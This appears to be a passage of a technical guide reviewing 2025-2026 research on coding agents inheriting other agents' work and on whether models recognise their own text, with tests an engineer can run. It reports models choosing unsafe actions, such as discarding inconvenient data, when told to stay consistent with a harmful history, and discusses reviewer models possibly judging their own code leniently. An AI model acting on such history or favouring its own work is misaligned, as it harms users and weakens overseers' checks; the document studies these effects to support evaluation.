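A plausible reason is that a model writes the file from the repository, which the next agent can read for itself. Most of the generated files included an overview of the codebase, but agents with an overview did not reach the relevant files any sooner. A developer can add something the code doesn't contain, such as an unusual convention or the reason for a decision. Using a stronger model to write the file did not consistently help.

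These averages give little information about what happens when an instruction is wrong. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents followed the files closely. They used a package manager called `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents would probably follow a wrong instruction just as closely.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. Context files made no measurable difference to correctness. Agents mostly failed because they implemented a feature badly, and rarely because they lacked a fact about the project. However, the experiment was small and could only rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 points, so it would not have detected a loss the size of SWE-Maintain's 5.6 points.

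### Documents that models edit again and again

Progress notes, specifications and tickets pose a different problem because successive episodes rewrite them. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much of a document survives such rewriting. They gave a model a real document and an instruction to transform it, then started a new session and asked it to undo the change. One pair of instructions splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect editor would return the original document, so the researchers could score the result against the original without writing a model answer.

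They chained ten of these round trips, making 20 edits in all, and tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. For each field they wrote a program to score how well the contents of the two versions matched. Reordering a recipe's ingredients didn't lower the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowered it a lot. By this measure, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average for all 19 was 50%.

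Python code was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models completed all 20 edits with essentially no loss. An engineer who has watched a model handle code well may therefore trust it too much with the accompanying design note.

A short trial would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly identical scores after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but after 20 edits they had fallen to 48.3 and 64.1. When given tools to read and write files and run code, the four models tested lost a further 6 points on average. The tools were basic, and a product with better ones might do better.

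All three researchers work at Microsoft, and the company's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a diagnostic tool and points out that products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised software. The experiment also had no human editors for comparison, and its tasks restructured whole documents, which is a harsher test than adding a line to a progress file. Still, a project's notes can easily go through 20 edits, and in each new episode the model has only the latest version unless it looks through the history.

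Each model in the study received its own previous output at every step, and the researchers did not test models taking turns. The study therefore doesn't show that models do worse with their own text than with anyone else's. The losses come from repeated rewriting, regardless of who wrote the text.

### What a model's own transcript does

Huang and colleagues, whose UMAP example showed how a model's earlier turns can introduce a bug, also measured how much leaving out those turns would hurt a model's answers. They had four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer each message in real chat logs with different amounts of the conversation included. GPT-5 judged the answers.

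Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better. Models that saw the full text tended to go over their earlier answers again. Keeping only the most recent exchange also often worked well. Removing the whole conversation lowered quality a lot, but removing only the model's replies lowered it slightly, partly because 36.4% of users' later messages made sense entirely on their own.

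The researchers also used school maths problems that a user reveals one piece at a time. Accuracy partly recovered when they removed the model's previous replies. In some conversations, the model had invented a detail early on and kept using it. In another, it had continued a flawed line of reasoning until it concluded the problem was impossible.

These were chats, whereas a coding session's transcript holds test results and file contents that one sentence couldn't preserve. A guess can also become a stated fact in a summary, as happened with episode A's design note. A fresh session with a short, checked hand-off is worth trying when an agent seems stuck, but these results don't show that it's better in general.

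Agents get stuck in a particularly frustrating way when they repeat a command that has just failed. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), Gumaan tested this with six small models, ranging from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The usual practice is to add the failed call and its error message to the transcript and let the model continue. Gumaan measured what this does to the probability of the same call:

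```text
gain = log P(failed call | context before the attempt)
     − log P(failed call | context after the failure)
```

The average gain was negative for all six models, meaning that the record of the failure made a repeat more likely on average. When the models wrote their most likely next call, they reproduced the failed one exactly on an average of 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure was in the transcript. The three models in the SmolLM2 family repeated the call on 27% to 43% of items. The other three did so on 3% or fewer, although the probability of a repeat rose for them too.

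To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, and marking the call as a failure changed the effect only slightly, so the model was mostly copying the text in its context. Gumaan made the failing calls by introducing errors into correct ones, so that every model was tested on the same items. The models had therefore not written the calls they copied.

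Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat itself did not help. Deleting the failed attempt and trying again worked worst, because it recreated the context that had led to the failure. There is no evidence for any of this in large models, and the effect weakened as model size increased. But a list of failed approaches in a progress file could still safely describe each failure and leave out the exact command.

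Large models showed a different weakness when explicitly told to stay consistent with earlier actions. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 short scenarios. Each scenario listed three harmful actions already taken, such as discarding inconvenient survey data, and offered two safe and two unsafe next steps. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe step. When the prompt included an added sentence requiring the model to "stay consistent with the strategy shown in the prior history", the same four models chose an unsafe step in 91% to 98% of scenarios.

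The sentence had little effect by itself. When all three past actions were safe, no model chose an unsafe step more than 8% of the time. Smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly resisted, choosing unsafe steps in 7% to 22% of scenarios. Some other models often chose unsafe steps even with the neutral prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of scenarios, though this fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options.

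The history was in a user message, so it resembles an artifact more than the model's own turns. Rodríguez Salgado wrote it, and no version of the test attributed the actions to someone else. The result therefore shows that the models followed an instruction about the past, but it is weak evidence that they did so because the record was their own. The models also had reasoning switched off and named an action without carrying it out.

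Even so, project instructions often include a request to follow existing patterns. If the pattern is to skip a permission check or suppress an error, that request could conflict with good judgement in much the same way. A safer request would be to match the project's style and report any existing practice that looks wrong.

### What to run before agents build on agent work

The easiest check, taken from SWE-Maintain, is to run every earlier test on the starting code before a new episode and again after it ends. If any test fails at the start, an engineer should make the repair a separate task before asking for anything new. A review by the same model is a poor substitute because the model may be lenient toward its own work.

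The tests need evidence that the earlier episode lacked. For the parser, someone in accounts could supply a few real invoices from each country, with the correct amounts. One German invoice would expose the faulty comma rule. If an agent has rewritten established code, CodeThread suggests adding tests for invalid inputs and errors, and comparing the old and new versions on the same awkward examples.

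A team that wants to know how its own agents perform can then run the paired test:

1. Choose pairs of past changes where the second builds on the first, and write tests for both that the agent cannot see.
2. Restore the repository to its state before the first change, and remove later history that would reveal the answers.
3. Have the agent make the first change, and keep the result even if it fails.
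4. Give the agent the second task in two fresh sessions, one on its own version and one on the developers' version. Use the same model, instructions and limits, with memory off.
5. Score the new task alone, then score it again with all the earlier tests included.
6. Repeat some runs from identical code, to see how much the results vary by chance.

Where possible, a third starting point should use another model's code that passes and fails the same tests as the agent's own. Neither published study includes this comparison. Without it, a team can learn that inherited code harms later work, but not whether the harm depends on which model wrote the code.

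Small losses take many pairs to detect. In SWE-Maintain, the two starting points gave different results on the stricter measure in about a fifth of pairs. At that rate, a team would need about 80 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point loss, and about 500 for a 5.6-point loss. Running one task many times doesn't replace having many tasks. A small team will probably learn more by counting how often its agents leave earlier tests failing, which requires no comparison.

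Documents need a longer trial. An engineer can copy a progress file, list 20 facts in it that matter, and have the agent update the copy through 20 ordinary sessions. Checking the copy against the list every few sessions shows which facts disappeared or changed, and roughly when. To test an instruction file, the engineer can run the same set of tasks with and without it. If a generated file doesn't improve the results, the team can delete it to save the cost of processing it, keeping only the lines that a person has checked and that an agent couldn't work out from the code.

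## Asking a model whether it wrote something

If episode C is lenient with B's change, one possible reason is that the model recognised the code as its own. The obvious way to test this ability is to show the model code in a fresh session and ask whether it wrote it. Several research groups have tried this, and for a while their results seemed to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement comes from how they asked the question and scored the answers.

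### One item or two

In the single-item test, the model reads one text and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it. In the pairwise test, it reads two answers to the same task, its own and another author's, and guesses which is its own. Both tests start from a fresh session, so nothing in the context reveals the author.

The single-item test is closer to C's situation, since a reviewer normally gets one change and has nothing to compare it with. The pairwise test is more like an agent choosing between two candidate fixes. It's easier because the model can compare the texts, but this also lets it do well without recognising its own writing. For example, a model that always picks the longer answer will score well if its own answers are usually longer.

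Guessing scores 50% in the pairwise test. In the single-item test, a model that can't recognise its own outputs can get almost any score, depending on how often it answers yes and how many of the items are its own.

### Balanced accuracy

Suppose an engineer shows a model 300 functions, of which it wrote 100. If it answers "no" every time, it is right about the other 200 and scores 66.7% without having to read any of them. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the model's own items and everyone else's items equal weight:

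```text
BA = ½ (P(yes | own) + P(no | other))
```

Here P(yes | own) is the share of the model's own items for which it answers "yes", and P(no | other) is the share of other authors' items for which it answers "no". Always answering "no" gives ½(0% + 100%), or 50%, and so does always answering "yes".

Suppose another model says yes to 89% of its own items and 72% of other people's. It correctly says no to only 28% of other people's items, so its balanced accuracy is ½(89% + 28%), or about 58%. Its raw accuracy on the same 300 functions would be about 48%, far below that of the model that always says no, even though its answers contain a little information about who wrote the code and the other model's contain none.

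Those two yes-rates were measured on Grok 4 Fast, one of five models that *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested on their own code. The others were GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model solved three sets of Python problems, then judged all of its own solutions along with those of two other models. The table shows the results for MBPP, a set of 257 short exercises.

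| Model | Says yes to its own code | Says yes to others' code | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2% | 65.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 29% | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 76% | 72% | 43.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 80% | 42.5% | 53.8% |

Claude Haiku has the highest raw accuracy and the lowest balanced accuracy. Raw accuracy alone would rank the models by how rarely they answered yes.

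Across all three problem sets, every model's balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%. After Barkhordar and Thapa corrected for the number of tests, only two of the 15 results differed clearly from chance, both from Grok 4 Fast (54.0% and 58.2%). There may be a faint signal, but it is too weak to help an engineer judge whether a model wrote a particular file.

GPT-5 never said yes in 1,668 items and declined to answer another 5% to 10%, usually explaining that it couldn't know, which seems fair for a model with no memory of earlier sessions. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava et al., 2025) ran a similar test and found GPT-5 reasoning that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". GPT-5's balanced accuracy of 50% is therefore not evidence that it can't recognise its code, since a model with this policy would give the same answers either way.

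### Picking the longer solution

A pairwise test avoids this reluctance because the model has to choose. Barkhordar and Thapa ran it on the MBPP solutions for 14 combinations of model and opponent, and the scores ranged from 29% to 84%. Some of the results are below, along with how often the model's own solution was longer.

| Model asked | Other author | Picked its own | Its own was longer |
|---|---|---|---|
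| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.9% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 81.2% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 30.5% | 6% |

The two right-hand columns have a correlation of 0.93 across all 14 combinations. On GPT-5's pairs with Grok, always picking the longer solution would score 97.5%, compared with GPT-5's 81.9%.

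Claude Haiku tended to identify its own code correctly when the alternative was DeepSeek's and incorrectly when the alternative was GPT-5's. It was probably choosing in the same way both times. DeepSeek, which wrote the shortest code of the four models tested against one another, scored about 30% against every opponent. A score that far below 50% means it could tell the two solutions apart but usually claimed the wrong one.

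The 14 combinations share models and problems, so the correlation is only descriptive, but the individual pairs support the same reading. When Claude Haiku's solutions were paired with DeepSeek's, Haiku was right in 90% of the 227 pairs where its own solution was longer and in 36% of the 28 where it was shorter.

Longer solutions tended to include a docstring, a description of what a function does, placed at the top of it. GPT-5 always wrote one, and Grok wrote one for 17% of its solutions. When both solutions had docstrings, GPT-5 picked the longer one only about half the time, so it was probably going by the documentation rather than length. Most of the scores also fell to about chance when the researchers stripped out comments and docstrings and standardised the names.

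*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests why a model might do this. In nine evaluations, models' descriptions of their own behaviour were mostly descriptions of AI assistants in general. Barkhordar and Thapa told each model to decide based on its "coding style, conventions, and typical approach". If a model bases its idea of its own style on how AI assistants generally write, it will tend to claim whichever solution is tidier and better documented, even if its own code is terse.

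### Getting the names backwards

Barkhordar and Thapa also showed models two solutions, named the two models that had written them, and asked which solution a particular one had written. The model answering did not have to be one of those two. Grok-Code-Fast-1 had the best score, 82%, when it picked out Claude Haiku's code from DeepSeek's. Always picking the longer solution would have scored 89%.

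GPT-5.3-Codex was shown pairs of solutions, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which was Opus's. It was right in 7.8% of 257 pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It usually picked the solution with a docstring, but Opus had written a docstring in only 7 of its 257 solutions.

The model may have relied on a belief about Claude models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 documents 98% of its solutions, or it may have assumed that the more polished code came from the stronger model. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In either case, the model could tell the two styles apart but swapped their names. If the researchers had averaged this score with a few high ones, the result would have looked like chance.

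Asking about both authors in turn helps show whether a model's answer depends on the name in the question. When asked for Gemini's solution instead, GPT-5.3-Codex was right 31.1% of the time. Its two answers assigned one solution to each author in 75% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With pairs from Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed good at finding Claude's code, with 77.3% correct. But when asked for DeepSeek's, it picked the same solution in 90% of pairs, so the name made hardly any difference to its answer.

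Simple rules don't explain one result as well: GPT-5.3-Codex distinguished Gemini 2.5 Flash's code from GPT-5's 76% of the time, compared with 53% for the best rule. GPT-5.3-Codex is closely related to GPT-5 and may have been able to recognize its style. If so, that would matter to a company that uses different models from the same family to write and review code.

Models did no better when they had more names to choose from. Bai and colleagues gave ten models a list of all ten names and asked which model had written a text. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. At least 94% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. The reasoning of four models showed that they often associated good writing with those families. At one point, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" on the grounds that it hadn't been released.

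A model may misidentify itself. When Bai and colleagues asked GLM-4.5 who it was, half of its answers named Claude. The forum post *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports similar errors in newer models, including Kimi K2.5. For these models, "Did you write this?" and "Did Kimi write this?" are different questions, and a wrong answer to the second is weak evidence about how the model would answer the first.

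### How the format changes the score

All of the code in those tests reached the model in a user message. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues varied this along with the other conditions. They tested 21 models on summaries of how-to articles, general chat, answers to safety-related questions, and code. They either quoted the text in a user message or placed it in an assistant turn, as if the model had just written it. When they used an assistant turn, the prompt included a warning that another model's text might have replaced the original.

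The user message resembles C's review, and the assistant turn resembles B checking its own work before the session closes.

Stronger models tend to score higher when the alternative is a weaker model's text, so St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would score if the alternative came from an equally capable model. They measured capability with Elo scores from Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The averages below use their figures for the 12 models that have estimates in all four formats.

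| Format | Average of 12 models | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen 3.0 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, in a user message | 58.1% | 72.2% | 53.0% | 78.4% |
| Pair, in assistant turns | 59.8% | 79.2% | 52.4% | 71.9% |
| Single item, in a user message | 53.7% | 61.5% | 60.1% | 51.4% |
| Single item, in an assistant turn | 51.6% | 54.4% | 49.3% | 51.7% |

Qwen would look like one of the best models at recognising its own text in a pairwise study, but very poor at it in a single-item study. GPT-4.1 does noticeably better than chance in only one of the four formats. The single-item scores are balanced, so a tendency to say yes or no doesn't explain the lower figures.

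Before the adjustment for capability, median accuracy was higher for text in a user message than in assistant turns. The adjusted averages for pairs don't show this difference, and some individual models did better with the user message while others did better with assistant turns. With single items, the assistant turn gave the lower average, and every model's estimate was within 5 points of chance.

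The role label may be part of the reason. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put identical text in an assistant, user or system message and asked 25 open-weight models who had written it. Seven reliably identified only the text in the assistant message as their own, whether or not they had written it. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for text in an assistant message and at most 0.07 for the same text elsewhere. Such a model can mistake a prefill that someone else wrote for its own output. If every item in a test is in an assistant turn, they all have the same label, and the model has to ignore it to answer correctly.

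Subject matter also made a large difference, which varied by model. Qwen 3.0 80B picked its own text about 95% of the time for summaries. Most of the reasoning models did best on the safety questions. In the single-item test, Claude Opus 4.1 did well on summaries, chat and safety questions but not on code. C's task is to judge a single piece of code, so a good score on summaries would be a poor guide to performance on it.

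### The quality heuristic

A model that claims whichever text looks better as its own is using what St. Amand and colleagues call the quality heuristic. To test for it, they repeated their questions in almost the same words but asked which response was of higher quality. In the pairwise test, the models that most often picked their own text as theirs also tended to pick it as the better one. Scores on one question accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in scores on the other, depending on the subject.

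On its own this doesn't settle much, because a model that recognised its own text and favoured it for that reason would produce the same pattern. The leaderboard scores are better evidence, since they come from people. With pairs in a user message, a model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points by which it outranked the other author. Against much stronger authors, accuracy fell below 50%. A preference for good writing can explain why a model would consistently claim a stronger model's work, but self-recognition can't.

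The heuristic explains only part of the results. The gap in Elo scores explained 23% to 34% of the variation in a model's accuracy, depending on the format. With the gap removed, 17 of 23 models still did clearly better than chance on pairs in a user message, and 19 of 23 did on single items.

I am cautious about calling that remainder self-recognition. An Elo score averages over many kinds of question, so two models with equal scores may differ a lot at coding. The researchers also did not control for length or correctness, and length closely tracked the scores in *Style, Not Self*. Some models probably recognise their own text to a degree, but how much is still unclear.

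### Why the earlier studies disagreed

The first widely cited result was positive. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. When shown its own summary alongside another, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time. The other summaries came from the two weaker models and from people, so a model could have done well by choosing the better summary. Llama 2, the weakest of the three, could not tell its summaries from those of the other two models.

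GPT-4 was no better at ruling out Llama 2's summaries than GPT-3.5's, even though the gap in ability between GPT-4 and Llama 2 was larger. This result fits the quality heuristic less well. All three models scored lower in the single-item test, where GPT-4 hardly ever labeled a summary as its own and the other two did so too often.

When the alternatives include human text, a model can also succeed by spotting machine writing in general. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models whether texts came from a person or a machine. The eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were right about 94% of the time on average. They were right 91.3% of the time on their own text and 91.5% of the time on text from other 2026 models. A high score at telling machine text from human text therefore shows very little about self-recognition.

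*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models of widely varying ability and used no human-written answers. Each model wrote questions meant to help it identify its own answers, and later had to pick out its answer from a set of two, three or five. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. The results were similar when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred. The researchers found no consistent self-recognition and concluded that the models were trying to pick the best answer.

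Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year later, but part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. In their yes-or-no test, each model had written one text in ten, so always answering "no" scored 90%. Most models scored below that, which the researchers counted as failure. Grok 4 Fast, which said "yes" to 89% of its own texts and 72% of the others, would have scored about 34% on this test, even though it said "yes" more often to its own. Their naming test doesn't have this flaw, but it doesn't separate recognising a style from knowing which name belongs to it.

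St. Amand and colleagues argue that these studies measured different things and so don't really contradict each other. They did not rerun the older experiments, so this is an interpretation, but their own results make it convincing. The same model can pass or fail depending on whether it sees one text or two, and a strong model will usually appear to recognise itself when its text is compared with text from weaker models.

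### A test for the invoice project

The company with the invoice parser could run its own test in an afternoon. It should use the model that does its reviews and the kind of code that model is given.

1. Collect at least 100 functions that the model wrote and 100 that other authors wrote for the same tasks. Include a stronger model, a weaker one and, if people contribute to the project, some of their code. Report the results for each author separately.
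2. Remove anything that identifies the author outright, such as a name in a comment or leftover formatting from a model's reply. Discard pairs where the two solutions are identical.
3. Present the code the way the model would meet it at work. For C, that means file contents or a user message, with no earlier turns.
4. Run the single-item test. Use "1" and "2" as the answers and ask about each item twice, swapping which one means yes.
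5. Run the pairwise test, showing each pair in both orders.
6. Count refusals and unclear replies separately, and leave them out of the yes-rates.
7. Report both yes-rates and the balanced accuracy, with a margin of error.
8. Score some simple rules on the same pairs, such as picking the longer solution or the one with a docstring. Then ask the model which solution is better and compare those answers with its claims of authorship.

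The second step matters because small leftovers in the output can account for a result. In one of the naming tests in *Style, Not Self*, GPT-5 did slightly better than any simple rule at identifying code written by the model Codestral. Codestral had left a stray formatting marker in 79 of its solutions. GPT-5 correctly judged 72% of those and exactly half of the rest. Davidson and colleagues found that when a model reached high accuracy on a particular question, its answer often had a distinctive opening, refusal or layout.

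The order of presentation is just as easy to get wrong. When Barkhordar and Thapa repeated one of their pairwise tests after six months, Claude Haiku gave the same answer on 97.5% of the pairs shown in the same order. When the order had changed, it picked the same solution only about three-quarters of the time. If a test uses authors' names, their order needs to be randomised separately from the order of the solutions. In an early version of the naming test, the first name always belonged to the author of the first solution. Eight of the ten runs scored between 86% and 99%, mostly because the prompt revealed the answer.

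With 100 functions in each group, the margin of error on balanced accuracy can reach 7 points either way, so a score of 55% would be indistinguishable from chance. With 400 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 3.5 points. If the pairwise score is high, the engineer should look at the pairs where the simple rules give the wrong answer. A model that still identifies its own code when that code is the shorter, less documented solution may be recognising something other than length and documentation. If its score drops sharply on those pairs, as Claude Haiku's did against DeepSeek, it probably isn't.

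If a model never says yes when asked whether it wrote something, finding out whether it can recognize its own writing requires the pairwise test or access to the probabilities behind its answers. Changing the prompt until it says yes would only change how readily it says yes.

### Short code and mostly small models

The solutions in *Style, Not Self* were all in Python and averaged between 7 and 20 lines, while a real change is often much longer. More text might give a model more evidence, though longer texts didn't help in Bai and colleagues' study. Of the five models that judged their own code, only GPT-5 was its developer's flagship, and the rest were small, fast or older. Each pair appeared once with one wording, and rewording the pairwise prompt for three of the models moved scores by up to 10 points.

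Stronger models might do better. In St. Amand and colleagues' pairwise tests, accuracy rose with a model's Elo score for all four kinds of text. Most of that relationship disappeared when they compared only models of similar ability, so it may largely reflect the quality heuristic. They caution that this restriction left few comparisons, and their newest models date from 2025.

Project files also tend to have more than one author. An engineer may have edited half of the parser, and another model may have added a function. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had six models each look for the part of its own story that a model had rewritten. The models did better than chance, but their accuracy depended heavily on which two models were involved. Stories are very different from code, and nobody has shown that a reviewer could do the same with a parser.

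Code can still carry traces of the model that wrote it. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, trained a classifier on programs from 20 models. It identified the right model 88.5% of the time, and 95.8% of the time when there were five candidates. Barkhordar and Thapa trained a much simpler classifier on their Python solutions, and it distinguished GPT-5's code from Gemini's in all 240 pairs. Given the same choice, GPT-5 was right 45% of the time. Models can also learn to recognise their own text with a few hundred training examples, so a poor score applies to the current model and the way the tester asked the question.

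## Detecting recognition that a direct question misses

GPT-5 never claimed a piece of code as its own, but it may still read its own code differently from code written by others. Episode C could review B's change more leniently without identifying the author.

When asked directly, a model can claim a passage as its own even if it is obviously unlike the model's usual writing. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) rewrote short passages in pirate dialect, placed them in eight models' own turns, and asked each model whether it had generated everything in those turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said no in 99.7% of trials. DeepSeek V3 almost never said no in 2,076 trials, and it accepted passages in capital letters just as readily. DeepSeek V3 can presumably tell pirate dialect from its usual prose, but it may treat anything in its own turn as its own, as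 several of the models that Li and colleagues tested did.

Some researchers have therefore examined models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as a model reads. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied three models with about 8 billion parameters each. When asked whether they had written a text, the models averaged 39% to 49% correct on yes-or-no answers. Using texts of known authorship, the researchers found patterns in the final layer that were typical of the model's own writing or of other writing. They classified new texts by the stronger pattern and edited the activations to push the model toward the matching answer. Average accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88% for the three models.

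This is weaker evidence of recognition than it sounds, because the researchers' classifier decided who had written each text and the edit made the model repeat that decision. The activations did contain information about the author, but the text does too, which is why outside classifiers can also identify authors. The experiment doesn't show that an unedited model uses this information. A better test would measure something the model does on its own whenever it reads.

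### Entropy

At every position in a text, a model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Entropy measures how widely it spreads that probability:

```text
H = −Σ p log p
```

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat.

Suppose the model has written `text.replace(` and assigns 90% probability to `","` and 10% to `"."` as the next token, treating each as a single token. The entropy is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.095 + 0.230, which is about 0.33 nats. It would be zero if the model were certain, 0.69 nats if the two tokens were equally likely, and 1.39 nats if four tokens were equally likely.

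Surprise is a related measure, equal to −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appears. The comma would give a surprise of about 0.11 nats and the point about 2.3. Entropy is the average surprise if the next token follows the model's probabilities.

A researcher measures entropy over a whole text by running the model over it and averaging the model's entropy across all positions. The model doesn't have to answer a question, so a reluctance to claim authorship can't affect the result.

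### Lower entropy on a model's own text

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports this measurement for five open-weight chat models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and then read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own set. If one model's answers were just easier to predict, all five models would have had their lowest average entropy on that same set.

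The entropy gap grew with model size. In models with about 2 billion parameters, it was close to zero, and some had slightly higher entropy on their own text. In models with about 70 billion, it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats, roughly equivalent to having 10% to 33% fewer plausible next tokens.

The paper also reports a much larger contrast, between Llama's median entropy on its own chat answers (0.02 nats) and on ordinary web pages (1.74 nats). But web pages differ from chat answers in subject, style and formatting, so authorship can explain only part of the difference.

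Training after the initial stage seems to produce the gap. The original version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had learned only to predict text, read the chat model's answers with about the same entropy as other models' answers. G. and Lindsey traced the change in OLMo-3 32B, whose developers have released a version from each stage of training:

| Version of OLMo-3 32B | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
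|---|---|
| After learning to predict text | About the same |
| After training on example answers | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | Lower everywhere |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower everywhere, by a wider margin |

"Elsewhere" means in a user message or with no chat formatting, which is closer to how a stored file reaches a later episode. A test that put all the text in the assistant's turn could therefore produce a gap that would never appear in episode C.

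Part of the effect comes from how surprising the input is. G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed context, sometimes a likely one and sometimes an unlikely one, and measured how the entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

```text
ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β
```

H is the entropy before the new token, S is the surprise of that token, and ΔH is the change in entropy that follows. A token more surprising than expected raised the entropy, and a less surprising one lowered it. The slope, a, was similar with and without chat formatting. The constant, β, was near zero for web text but strongly negative in chat, so in chat the entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected.

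Another author's text usually contains more words to which the model assigned low probability, and these keep its entropy higher. G. and Lindsey confirmed the link by editing the activations that track surprise, which moved Llama's entropy in the expected direction. They don't claim that this explains the whole gap.

The models tested were well behind the best available, and the questions were simple. The tests didn't include coding sessions, where a model's own words alternate with file contents and test results. It would be risky to assume the same gap for a code reviewer without measuring it.

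### Recognition or familiarity

Low entropy on a text could mean that the model recognises its own writing, or only that the text is easy for it to predict. These explanations overlap, because without a memory of earlier sessions, any recognition has to start from familiarity. It is harder to tell whether the model does anything more with that familiarity.

Llama doesn't identify every text it can easily predict as its own. A follow-up study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), asked Llama-3.1-70B whether it had written various short texts. The model gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries of news articles, but near zero for famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it had memorised and predicted with very low entropy.

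That rules out low entropy as the only explanation for its answers. But Llama has also learned who wrote the Declaration, and that information could override any sense of familiarity. This problem wouldn't arise with an unsigned parser, which has no famous author. Llama also labeled summaries from its earlier version, before chat training, as its own about as confidently as summaries it had written itself, which suggests that its answers reflected whether it could have written the text.

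G. and Lindsey also showed that entropy can change while the author stays the same. They asked Llama to describe haggis, then asked it to think of any food and started its reply with the first words of its haggis answer. Its entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than after the original request, and the same happened with seven other topics. Chat models tend to settle on a topic before they write the first word, and here the opening probably didn't match the topic Llama had settled on.

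An engineer can't use entropy to prove that a model wrote a particular file. A model might have low entropy on standard code that every model has seen many times, and high entropy on its own code in an unfamiliar setting. To separate recognition from familiarity, an experiment would need text by another author that the model can predict as easily as its own. Neither of these studies included that comparison.

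### The default assistant voice

Developers train a chat model mainly to write as one character, the default helpful assistant. A user or developer can ask for a different character, and this affects which texts the model labels as its own.

G. had Llama write summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, then asked it in its default role whether the summaries were its own. On average, it gave the librarian's summaries a 0.89 probability of being its own and the pirate's 0.05. Llama claimed a character's summaries less often the more they raised the default assistant's entropy compared with the character's own (a correlation of −0.81).

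Llama's judgments of authorship changed when it answered in character. As a pirate, it gave a probability of 0.97 that it had written the dragon's summaries, but as a dragon, it gave only 0.30 for the pirate's. The best sign that one of the most distinctive characters had written a text was that Llama predicted the text better in that character than as the default assistant. G. also tried 22 other characters in place of the default assistant, which was still among the three best comparisons for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

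This didn't work for characters close to the assistant, and G. found no equivalent comparison that explained the assistant's own answers. These are correlations in a single model, so the explanation is tentative.

Entropy depended less on the default voice. When G. and Lindsey told all five of their models to write and read as pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own answers. A model might deny writing something in an unusual style even though it can predict that text more easily than another model's attempt at the same style.

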